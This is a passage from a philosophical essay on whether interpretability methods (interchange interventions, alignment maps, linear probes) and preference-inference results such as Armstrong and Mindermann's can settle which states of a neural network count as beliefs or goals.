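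The obvious algorithm takes four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. It sets B₁ to 1 if A₁ and A₂ are the same and to 0 if they differ. It compares A₃ and A₄ in the same way to set B₂, then compares B₁ and B₂ to set the output, C. Engineers call each of these comparisons an XNOR gate, so the algorithm is a circuit of three XNOR gates.

To test whether a network works this way, researchers can use an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have had on a different input. On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the algorithm sets B₁ to 1, B₂ to 0 and C to 0. On the input 0, 1, 1, 1, it sets B₂ to 1. If we run the first input again but give B₂ its value from the second, C changes from 0 to 1. If a network runs this algorithm, some part of its activations should correspond to B₂, and copying that part from the second run into the first should change the network's answer in the same way.

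The general condition uses two maps. Let τ translate states of the network L into states of the algorithm H, and let ω translate interventions on L into interventions on H. Then H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention *i* that ω translates,

τ(Run(L with *i*)) = Run(H with ω(*i*)).

In words, changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm.

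In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, B₁ corresponds to a pair of units. One computes A₁ − A₂ and the other A₂ − A₁, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The two units have equal values exactly when the inputs match, so B₁ is whether those values are equal, rather than the value of either unit.

In a network trained on the same puzzle, researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to any sets of units, but they found the variables after rotating the coordinates they used to describe a layer's activations. This rotation is one kind of alignment map, a function that converts activations to new coordinates without losing information. To intervene, the researcher applies the map, swaps the coordinates that stand for B₂, reverses the map and lets the network continue. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives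 the answer the algorithm predicts.

Researchers usually guess the algorithm first, then train the map until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. A high score may therefore be due partly to the network and partly to the map.

### One system, two sets of variables

Geiger and colleagues also describe a second circuit for the same puzzle. Its variable D₁ computes whether A₁ and A₂ are the same. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output C copies D₂. No other part of the circuit uses D₁, and no component compares A₃ with A₄ separately.

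But suppose we define B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are the same and 0 otherwise. Then B₂ is 1 exactly when A₃ and A₄ match. If we also rename D₁ as B₁, every state of the second circuit translates into a state of the first, and back again. Interventions also translate, although they can become complicated. Setting B₁ to 0 overwrites one value in the first circuit, but in the second it requires setting D₁ to 0 and also changing D₂ so that it depends only on A₃ and A₄.

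Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the second circuit computes B₁ and B₂ in a minimal sense, since the translation lets an experimenter control the circuit in all the ways the algorithm describes. They grant that many people will feel it doesn't really compute them, and attribute this to views about what makes a good explanation. The thermostat with a third register raised a similar difficulty, because one could subtract the third number from the temperature reading or add it to the target.

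*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under matching interventions doesn't show where in the low-level system each high-level variable is. Locating the variables requires an alignment that assigns separate parts of the system to separate variables, and the choice of translation affects what those parts are.

### Any algorithm in any network

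Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if there is no limit on the alignment map. They proved that one can then align any algorithm with any network, on five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, for every possible output, some activations would lead to that output.
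- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task, so its ordinary outputs agree with the algorithm's.

These conditions are mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that, if rounding is ignored, the second condition almost always holds for untrained transformers, the usual design of language models. The theorem covers interventions that use values taken from real inputs, as the swaps above do.

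Such a map exists because every input produces different activations. A complicated enough map can therefore identify the input and compute any algorithm's variables from it, even if the network doesn't compute them. After the swap, the reversed map has to produce activations that the network turns into the answer the algorithm predicts, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

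The experiments show that this can happen in practice. In one task, indirect object identification, a model might read that Juana and Kristi have found a mango, followed by the words "Kristi gave it to", and it should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the names. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on untrained language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that couldn't do the task. On the puzzle about pairs, which they call hierarchical equality, they got over 80% in small random networks.

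These scores can't be evidence that the random networks were running the algorithms, because without the swaps those networks don't give the right answers. A researcher who reported only the scores would be attributing to the network a variable that her map had supplied.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem proves that a map exists, but the map requires perfect information about the activations and the rest of the network. They call this a form of extreme overfitting, which means matching the examples at hand without capturing a pattern that holds for others. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data. When they tested maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, accuracy was low. But the maps in the main experiments did work on new test examples, so they had done more than memorise the training set. For an algorithm that copies the first object in the puzzle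 into a variable, accuracy stayed around 50% even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough.

The result depended heavily on how complex the map was. A language model with 410 million weights began to learn the name task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps, which can only multiply and add, came near a perfect score only once training was complete, and their accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely. So a trained network differs from a random one, but the difference disappears if the map is powerful enough.

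The theorem raises a deeper problem than the calculator did. Researchers have ample evidence, because they can read every weight and activation in these networks and run any experiment they like. But if all alignment maps were equally legitimate, there would be no fact about which of two algorithms with the same outputs a network runs, and further experiments could not resolve this indeterminacy.

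### Many explanations without exotic maps

Rival explanations can arise even without powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tried two algorithms built from simpler logic gates, and both could be matched to the network's units with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, in 159 ways altogether.

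They also worked in the other direction and found 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, each with about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. Across a larger set of trained networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one matching under the first method, and none had exactly one interpretation under the second. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000.

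These totals exaggerate the problem for attitude types, because many of the rival explanations place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By the principle of representation independence, a belief stays a belief if the network stores it elsewhere and changes the operations to match. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from larger models. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, or sets of connections that perform a task, from five language models copying a sequence of words. The circuits differed between common and rare words. But connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and the researchers could swap internal states between the two conditions. They found no reliable evidence that the models used different computations.

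Differences in location don't explain everything that Méloux and colleagues found, because two different algorithms fitted the same network. The number of explanations fell as networks were trained on more logic gates at once, with no clear further drop beyond four. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, which gives some reason to expect fewer rival explanations, but they are also much larger, which gives some reason to expect more. Nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a model of that size.

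Méloux and colleagues suggest two ways to respond. Researchers could stop expecting a single explanation and accept any that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Or they could add stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one in their experiments.

The relaxed response is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a model's answers, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the model has war as a goal. If one useful explanation includes that goal and another doesn't, she needs to know which will still be right in untested situations.

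### Linear maps and parasite features

The most common way to restrict the maps is to allow only linear ones. The way networks work gives this some support, because a single unit's weighted sum can recover any quantity that a linear map picks out. Geiger and colleagues list many studies that found variables with linear maps, in tasks such as arithmetic, factual recall and grammar. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that alignment maps between a network and an algorithm aren't unique, and it compares networks through simplified representations that linear maps connect to the original activations.

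But networks can also store variables nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's size stores a symbol's position and the vector's direction stores which symbol it is. No linear map separates the two, so a strict linear rule would miss variables that such a network uses.

Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment about a competent language model that continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". The experiment then adds a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. The model also has a direction in its activations that switches the verb between "is" and "are". A linear map can define a new coordinate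 halfway between this direction and the gender unit. If a researcher copies that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the model can switch to "are", as if it followed a rule that women take plural verbs.

The map has joined a direction that detects one thing to a direction that controls another, which Sutter and colleagues call a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can produce one whenever both directions exist and the activations are separated well enough, and that rotations can do so under stricter conditions. They then found the absurd gender rule in a real language model, without adding any units.

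Their other example tests a hypothesis that researchers might well have believed. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. According to a hypothesis from an existing benchmark, models do this as children learn to, by carrying a one when the units add up to more than nine. Sutter and colleagues found no matching variable in Llama using rotations, but they found one using a slightly more flexible linear map. When they deleted the two directions that the map used, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, whereas deleting random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. The model could evidently add almost as well without the supposed carrying variable, although they warn that networks sometimes make up for a missing part.

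The second circuit of Geiger and colleagues has the same structure as a parasite feature. Nothing in the circuit uses D₁, and changing B₁ affects the output only because the translation passes the change on to D₂. The circuit would still solve every puzzle without D₁. These facts about how the circuit runs give some support to the intuition that it doesn't compute B₁ and B₂ in the way the first circuit does, without appealing to what makes a good explanation.

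Something similar could easily happen with beliefs. Suppose one direction in a model tracks whether a text mentions a war, and another makes the model advise people to store food. A linear map could join them. Swaps would then make the model appear to believe that a war had started and to advise people accordingly, even if it never used the first direction when giving advice. To rule this out, researchers need to check that the model connects the two directions when they don't intervene.

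One such check is to see where the activations from ordinary inputs lie. When Sutter and colleagues mapped a real grammatical feature, whether the subject is singular or plural, each sentence's activations were already in the region that produces its verb form. With the parasite features, ordinary sentences' activations lay in a region where the output didn't change, and the detecting direction was at right angles to the controlling one. Successful swaps are necessary but not sufficient to show that a network runs an algorithm.

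### Whether the limit belongs to the network

Geiger and colleagues prefer explanations that generalise. A child who uses the three-gate algorithm to solve the pairs puzzle with shapes and faces should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. A map that works only for the examples used to find it is a poor guide to what the child or network will do next. They cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as judging whether a price in Turkish lira lies in a given range.

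They also hold that a good explanation depends on the goals and background knowledge of the people who use it. This doesn't make a network's operations depend on them, because the researcher's goals determine only which new inputs she cares about. Whether a map works on those inputs depends on the network, as the failure with unfamiliar names shows.

Ma and Kanai offer a more general way to separate the two contributions. An interpreter can choose labels freely but has less freedom in dividing a system into variables, because that division leads to predictions about what will happen when someone disturbs the system. The system's dynamics may then determine the right level of detail, for example the level at which its present state best predicts what it will do next. Ma and Kanai argue that a computational property can be independent of observers only if the dynamics determine it in this way,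 given a disciplined choice of variables.

This is a sensible standard, but their test for the choice of variables is too weak, because the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on random networks also made correct predictions about disturbances. The test should also require at least that the network do the task without help from the map and that the variable make a difference when the network runs normally. Whether a network meets these requirements is a fact about the network. The describer decides to impose them, but her reason doesn't depend on her purposes, since she wants to know what the network does, not what it can do with her map.

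It is harder to say how complex a map may be. A network's later layers can extract information that no single unit could read, so allowing only linear maps is too strict as a general rule. Yet allowing any map makes every claim trivial. Sutter and colleagues say they know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Requiring the map to be no more powerful than the layers after it would at least tie the limit to the network. But someone would still have to choose a measure of power, and two measures might rank the same pair of maps differently.

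Such choices matter only if they change whether a state counts as a belief or a goal. Two acceptable algorithms may attribute different logic gates to a network, while under both of them a given state responds to evidence and informs decisions as a belief does. The network then determines the state's type even though it doesn't determine the algorithm. If the state's type differs between acceptable algorithms, the type depends on a convention.

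A researcher who claims that a state is a belief should say which maps she allowed and whether the claim still holds if she allows different ones. She should also look for a map on which the same state is a goal, and test it just as thoroughly. Most published alignments cover only one favoured algorithm or a few, and a high score for "belief" is weak evidence if "goal" would have scored just as well.

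The theorem's fifth condition limits it to algorithms whose outputs match the network's, so many such claims are unaffected. A program that wants a war will usually act differently from one that believes a war has started, in which case at most one can match the network on every input. The theorem could undermine the distinction only if the two programs would behave alike on every input, which could happen if differences in their other beliefs and goals compensated for this one.

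## How beliefs and goals trade off in explaining behaviour

A bet shows how different beliefs and goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an ice-cream seller can choose to receive a prize either if tomorrow is wet or if it is dry, and she chooses wet. She may think rain is likely. Or she may think the chances are even, but choose wet because she sells nothing on wet days, when extra money would be worth more to her.

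### A bet on rain

Decision theorists call the value that someone places on an outcome its utility. On the standard theory, people choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over all the situations that might arise, of the probability of each situation times the utility of what they would get in it. Two explanations of the seller's choice then look like this:

| Explanation | Probability of rain | Utility of the prize if wet | Product | Probability of no rain | Utility of the prize if dry | Product |
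|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She expects rain | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| She needs money more when it rains | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The products are the same, so both explanations predict that she will bet on rain. They also agree about every other bet. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of situation *s* and *u*(*x*) the utility of prize *x*. For any other probabilities *q*(*s*), we can define a utility that depends on the situation as well as the prize:

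*v*(*s*, *x*) = *u*(*x*) × *p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)

Multiplying *v*(*s*, *x*) by *q*(*s*) gives *u*(*x*) × *p*(*s*) again, so every expected utility stays the same. The only restriction is that *p* and *q* must assign zero probability to the same situations. If the seller were certain it would stay dry, she would pay nothing for a bet on rain, however much she would value the money on a wet day.

Watching how she responds to evidence doesn't help to decide between the two explanations. Suppose she hears a dry forecast, which is three times as likely before a dry day as before a wet one. If she started with odds of 4 to 1 on rain, they fall to 4 to 3. If she started with even odds, they fall to 1 to 3, which gives probabilities of 0.25 for rain and 0.75 for dry. Multiplying these by the utilities 1.6 and 0.4 gives 0.4 and 0.3, which is also a ratio of 4 to 3, so she makes the same bets after the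 forecast on either explanation.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's choices obey certain rules, that person maximises expected utility for exactly one set of probabilities. He got a single set by assuming that a prize has the same utility in every situation, which excludes the table's second row. The seller's choices cannot test this assumption, because both explanations describe the same choices. For instance, one of Savage's rules requires someone who prefers one prize to another to prefer it whatever the weather, and the seller obeys this rule on both explanations. She can therefore be described as valuing money equally in all weathers, but her choices do not show that she does.

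Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that Savage's assumption that a prize has the same utility in every state can be satisfied in more than one way. Suppose a pound will be worth either one dollar or two dollars tomorrow, and a trader doesn't mind which of these outcomes she bets a dollar prize on. If a dollar has the same utility either way, she thinks the two exchange rates are equally likely. But she will value a one-pound prize twice as highly if it depends on the higher rate, because the pound will then buy two dollars. If the pound has the same utility either way instead, she must think the higher rate is twice as likely, which gives it a probability of two-thirds. Someone has to decide which currency has constant utility before Savage's theorem can be used to infer her beliefs.

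Researchers who study real choices usually assume either people's beliefs or their goals in order to infer the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. The work could do this because it is reasonable to assume that the players want to win. Researchers who infer goals instead often assume that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities.

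Even if we fix an agent's beliefs and assume a rule for how it chooses, many different sets of goals still fit its behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a family of reward changes that never affect what an agent does. For example, the agent could gain five points whenever it leaves the kitchen and lose five whenever it enters, with an adjustment if later points count for less. Along any route, these gains and losses cancel out except for an amount that depends only on where the agent started. Observing the agent in a second environment, where its actions have sufficiently different effects, can remove most of this ambiguity. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour also determines only part of an agent's model of the world.

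### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

These methods all assume something about how well the agent pursues what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what can be inferred about an agent's wants without such an assumption. People forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs, so their actions are an imperfect guide to their wants.

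In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, an agent's policy π specifies what it does in every situation. A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the agent wants to take it. A planner *p* turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes everything about the agent apart from its wants, such as its reasoning, its biases and its mistakes about the world. The pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the investigator already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so she can't learn anything more by observing the agent.

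A cleaning robot reaches a junction with its charger to the left and a dirty room to the right. It turns left when its battery is low and right when it is full. The natural explanation is that the robot wants a charged battery and a clean room, and knows which way to turn for each.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* that makes them compatible. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π, so that *p*(*R*) = π whatever *R* is. The robot could therefore want to flood the house but have a planner that ignores that goal. The theorem's other half is that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition. The policy therefore rules out some planners but no reward functions. This matters to anyone building a machine to give people what they want, because whatever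 the machine does, there is some reward function for which the result falls short of the best possible by at least half of the greatest possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three strange pairs that fit any policy. They need four ingredients:

- The indifferent planner, *i*, is the one in the proof, which follows π whatever the rewards.
- The greedy planner, *g*, takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward.
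- The matching reward function, *M*, gives 1 to the action that π prescribes in each situation and 0 to every other action.
- The negative of a planner, −*p*, does with any reward function what *p* would do with its opposite, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). The negative of the greedy planner therefore takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

| Pair | Reward for the turn the robot makes | Reward for the other turn | How the planner chooses |
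|---|---|---|---|
| (*i*, 0) | 0 | 0 | follows π regardless |
| (*g*, *M*) | 1 | 0 | takes the highest reward |
| (−*g*, −*M*) | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest reward |

All three explanations are compatible with the policy. The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function, including one that is zero everywhere. On this explanation, the robot wants nothing. The greedy planner takes the action with reward 1, which is the one π prescribes. On this explanation, the robot wants to make each turn for its own sake and doesn't care about the charger. The negative planner also returns π, since (−*g*)(−*M*) = *g*(*M*) = π by definition. On this explanation, the robot hates every turn it makes and always chooses the action it hates most.

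Negating both *p* and *R* leaves the behaviour π unchanged for any pair, so if *p*(*R*) = π, then (−*p*)(−*R*) = π. For example, a chess player who wants to win and chooses her moves well plays exactly like one who wants to lose and always chooses the worst move for losing.

### Why simplicity does not decide

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not reliably rule out these explanations, though most people would reject them as needlessly strange. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Suppose we have the shortest program that outputs any compatible pair (*p*, *R*). One more instruction, which applies *p* to *R*, gives π. A few more lines turn π into a planner that ignores its input, and attach a reward of zero. So the shortest program for (*i*, 0) is at most a few lines longer than the shortest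 program for any compatible pair. The same reasoning applies to the greedy pair and its negative. Turning a sensible pair (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) also takes very little code.

The result depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single character "0" and the programs for all other pairs are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which simple steps, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

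Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that the strange pairs are close to the simplest, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is much more complex, mainly because it contains a lot of information about people's mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The strange pairs contain no such information, because in each of them the agent falls short of what it wants by the same amount in every situation.

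This reason isn't conclusive, because the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour might combine realistic wants with realistic flaws. The program would then already contain the information about mistakes, so describing the sensible pair would take almost no extra information. That pair might therefore be slightly simpler than the indifferent and greedy pairs.

Simplicity would still not favour a sensible pair over its negative, because which pair has the extra minus signs depends on where one starts. A program that finds the lowest cost is no longer than one that finds the highest reward, and engineers write both.

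The comparison with costs suggests a different answer, which is that the definition of a goal excludes the negative pair, whatever the evidence. When a delivery company's software looks for the route with the lowest fuel cost, nobody concludes that its goal is high costs and that it is very bad at achieving them. If a goal is a state that steers action towards making its content true, then the software's goal is low costs, because that is what it steers towards.

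Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about an agent's wants or rationality that nobody could derive from observation alone. They argue that people must share many such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and what mistakes others make. But they also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and they conclude that any split into planner and reward also carries information about whoever made it.

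The assumption that agents generally act to achieve their goals seems to depend less on culture than judgements about which purchases are irrational do. Without this assumption, the word "goal" would have little use. But it can't apply to every action, since an addict may take a drug that she wants to give up. The assumption rules out an agent that always works against its own goals, but people can still disagree about which of a person's actions are the exceptions.

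### What access to the inside adds

An investigator has black-box access to a system if she can only give it inputs and watch its outputs. With white-box access, she can also follow the program step by step and change it. With labelled access, she would also know which parts hold beliefs, which hold goals and which choose actions. Researchers who have a neural network's weights have white-box access to it, but its variables are not labelled.

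White-box access can rule out explanations that behaviour leaves open. Behaviour provides only the equation *p*(*R*) = π, which the indifferent planner satisfies. But suppose the robot stores its reward function separately from its map of the house. An investigator can replace *R* with another reward function, *R*′, which gives points only for cleaning. If the robot then turns right even when its battery is low, it isn't an indifferent planner, which would have ignored the change. She can also restore *R* and edit the map so that the charger and the dirty room change places. If the robot now turns right when its battery is low, its turns depend on where it expects them to lead. If it wanted the turns themselves, as the greedy explanation holds, the edit should have made no difference.

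The negative pair passes all these tests. For every reward function *R*′, (−*p*)(−*R*′) = *p*(*R*′). So whatever the investigator writes into the store, someone who reads its contents with the opposite sign will predict the same behaviour. Both agree that the store holds a goal, but one thinks the robot wants a charged battery and the other thinks it wants a flat one. By contrast, the pair with zero reward removes the goal altogether. So access to a separate store can show that the system has a goal, but deciding between that goal and its opposite also requires assuming that agents generally steer towards their goals.

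Some systems don't store beliefs and goals separately. The robot's maker could have replaced the map and the reward function with a two-line table: turn left if the battery is low, turn right if it is full. The robot would behave just as before, but an investigator would find nothing she could edit to send it to a new destination. She could still define the robot's "preferences" as some complicated function of the table's contents, but the robot would not be computing that function. The alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues have the same weakness, since they can supply variables that a network never uses. The explanation with zero reward, which seemed absurd for the robot with a map, is a fair description of the robot with a table.

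Even if a program has clearly separate parts, its structure doesn't settle which are beliefs and which are goals. If two boxes in a diagram both receive observations and both feed a third box that chooses an action, swapping the labels "beliefs" and "goals" changes nothing, as with the two registers that had no sensor. An investigator could also label two wires "beliefs" and "goals" and call everything else the planner, which would be another form of the indifferent planner. To exclude such labellings, she needs laws like those in the data-type account, for example that observations change beliefs often and goals rarely.

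Suppose a machine that bets on rain stores the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 in one place and the utilities 1.6 and 0.4 in another. When it receives the dry forecast, the probabilities change to 0.25 and 0.75, and the utilities stay the same. This is good evidence about which numbers function as beliefs, and the seller's bets could never have provided it.

A second machine might store only the products, 0.8 and 0.2. When it receives the forecast, it triples the second number to 0.6, then bets on the outcome with the higher number after adjusting for the size of the prizes. It makes the same bets as the first machine and responds to evidence in the same way, but it contains no separate probability or utility. Nothing in its workings determines whether its 0.8 is 0.8 × 1 or 0.5 × 1.6, so the split is indeterminate and not just unknown. Its stored numbers combine the functions of a belief and a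 goal.

### Preferences written as probabilities

Active inference is a theory of brains that describes perception and action as forms of probabilistic inference. It is also used to build artificial agents. The theory represents an agent's preferences as probabilities, and some of its supporters conclude from this that desires are a kind of belief.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, set out the standard version. The agent has a generative model, which gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world and the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. It uses observations to estimate its current state and to improve the model. To decide what to do, it gives each possible plan a score called expected free energy, where lower is better. One part of the score favours plans that would reduce the agent's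 uncertainty. Another part, called risk, depends on what the agent wants:

risk = Σ *Q*(*s*) ln(*Q*(*s*) / *C*(*s*))

The sum is over the possible states of the world. *Q*(*s*) is the probability of reaching state *s* if the agent follows the plan, and *C*(*s*) is the probability of *s* in a separate "preference distribution". The risk is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

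For the robot with a low battery, let *C* give probability 0.9 to a charged battery and 0.1 to a flat one. If turning left would lead to the same probabilities, its risk is zero. If turning right would leave the robot charged with probability 0.2 and flat with probability 0.8, its risk is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. The robot gives each plan a probability proportional to *e* to the power of minus its score. If the plans are otherwise equal, turning left gets a probability of about 0.8, and the robot turns left.

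The formula has no separate symbol for reward or desire; the robot's wish for a charged battery appears as the 0.9 in *C*. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* shows how prior beliefs can replace the cost functions of older theories. In *Beyond desire?*, the philosopher Andy Clark argues that desires emerge as webs of prior "beliefs". Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, also sees no need to separate belief from desire. He defines desire as a series of inferences that starts from the agent's emotional state and ends with how much confidence to place in possible courses of action.

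The boldest form of this idea treats a single prediction as both belief and goal. A hungry rat predicts that it will not be hungry. The prediction is false, and the rat can remove the error either by changing the prediction or by eating. What it does depends on precision, the weight its brain gives the prediction relative to sensory evidence. If the weight is high enough, the rat keeps the prediction despite the evidence and eats to make it true.

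Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that one state can't be both a belief and a desire at the same time. Suppose someone's hand is at her side and she wants to grasp a mug 30 centimetres away. If her brain gives a weight of 0.9 to the prediction that her hand is at the mug, and 0.1 to her senses, the weighted average puts the hand 27 centimetres from her side before it has moved. With the weights reversed, the average is 3 centimetres, which is nearly right, but the prediction is now too weak to move her arm. Yet people can keep track of their hand while reaching, and they correct the movement if something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues also point to drug addiction, in which people may feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect no pleasure from. They accept that some levels of the brain may not separate beliefs from desires, but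 deny that this could be true of every level.

This objection doesn't apply to the robot, which has both an estimate of its current state and the distribution *C*. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue that the two versions of the theory are often confused, and that the version with a separate preference distribution has desires under another name. They imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue and explores an entirely blue world. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Its expectations and preferences are both probability distributions, but the agent revises its expectations using observations and uses its preferences as a standard for choosing plans.

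Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reach a similar conclusion. They grant that the mathematics has no term for desire, but they identify terms that encode what an agent desires and how strongly. Critics had asked why an agent that tries to avoid surprises wouldn't stay in a dark room for ever, since nothing unexpected happens there. Smith and colleagues simulate agents that leave the room for different reasons. In this version of the theory, an agent may leave to gain information or to reach an outcome it prefers, and the score for each plan counts these separately. They agree that models of simple movements may need no desires, and limit their claim to models of decisions.

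Much of the confusion arises because "belief" in this literature can mean any probability distribution, whatever the agent does with it. Under the data-type account, *C* would be a goal because of how the agent uses it, like the number 70 in the thermostat. The 0.9 in *C* would be a belief if observations of flat batteries lowered it and the agent used it to forecast the state of its battery.

It isn't enough for an agent to store its preferences separately from its beliefs. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations in which an agent learns its preferences by counting how often it meets each outcome, much as it learns about its surroundings. They compare the agent to a visitor who orders at random in a village restaurant, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that he must like it. In the simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often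 than its target came to prefer obstacles. Because the same evidence changes both stores in the same way, it is hard to see how such an agent could come to want one thing and expect another. But it still uses one store to predict and the other to choose, so its preferences fit the law for how goals affect action, though not the law that goals should be independent of evidence about what usually happens.

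Beliefs and desires also don't need separate stores. In *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes*, de Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024) describe a logic in which each agent has a single store of explicit beliefs. An agent desires that *p* if its store contains the sentence "if *p*, then I get a reward". A situation is possible, as far as the agent knows, if everything in the store is true there. It is attractive if at least one thing the agent desires is true there. Although both definitions draw on the same store, de Lima and colleagues prove that attraction can't be expressed in terms of belief and the logic's other attitudes. They acknowledge David Lewis's objection that beliefs and desires should be able to change independently, which is harder when every desire is also a belief.

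## Testing whether a vector plays the role of a belief

On the data-type account, a state is a belief because of what a system does with it. The system updates the state in response to evidence, uses inference to keep it consistent with other beliefs, and draws on it when choosing what to do. For a language model, the evidence is its input text and whatever training left in its weights, and choosing what to do mostly means producing the next piece of text.

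*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives an example of a test for the reading step. A user is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Suppose researchers find the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and change it to mark the sentence as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it gives some protection, this is evidence that the model was using the state as a belief about umbrellas. If the model produces gibberish, the researchers may just have damaged the model.

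Most research on beliefs in language models has started with probes instead, which are easier to build than such tests.

### What a successful probe shows

A probe can succeed on a network that has no beliefs. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) compares this to tracks in the snow, which carry information about the animals that passed even though the snow knows nothing about them.

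Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses Shannon's measure of information to make the point precise. Let Z be a property, such as whether a sentence is true, and let *h* be the activations. The information that *h* carries about Z is

I(Z; *h*) = H(Z) − H(Z | *h*)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once *h* is known. If half the sentences in a test are true, H(Z) is one bit. A probe's expected loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, can't be lower than H(Z | *h*). So if a probe's expected loss is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about whether a sentence is true. This calculation doesn't depend on what the network does with the activations afterwards.

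The format of the information matters too. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that would help a system, information in a format that later stages could read, and information that those stages actually read. Signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them further before a simple decoder could identify it. A rat in a maze might have easily readable information about the texture of the walls but no use for it. A successful linear probe shows that information is present and easy to read, but the network may still ignore it.

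Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the problem in an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Someone forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys shares according to his own predictions. A probe can transform a network's states in the same way, because it is trained to be accurate, regardless of how the network uses those states.

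Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

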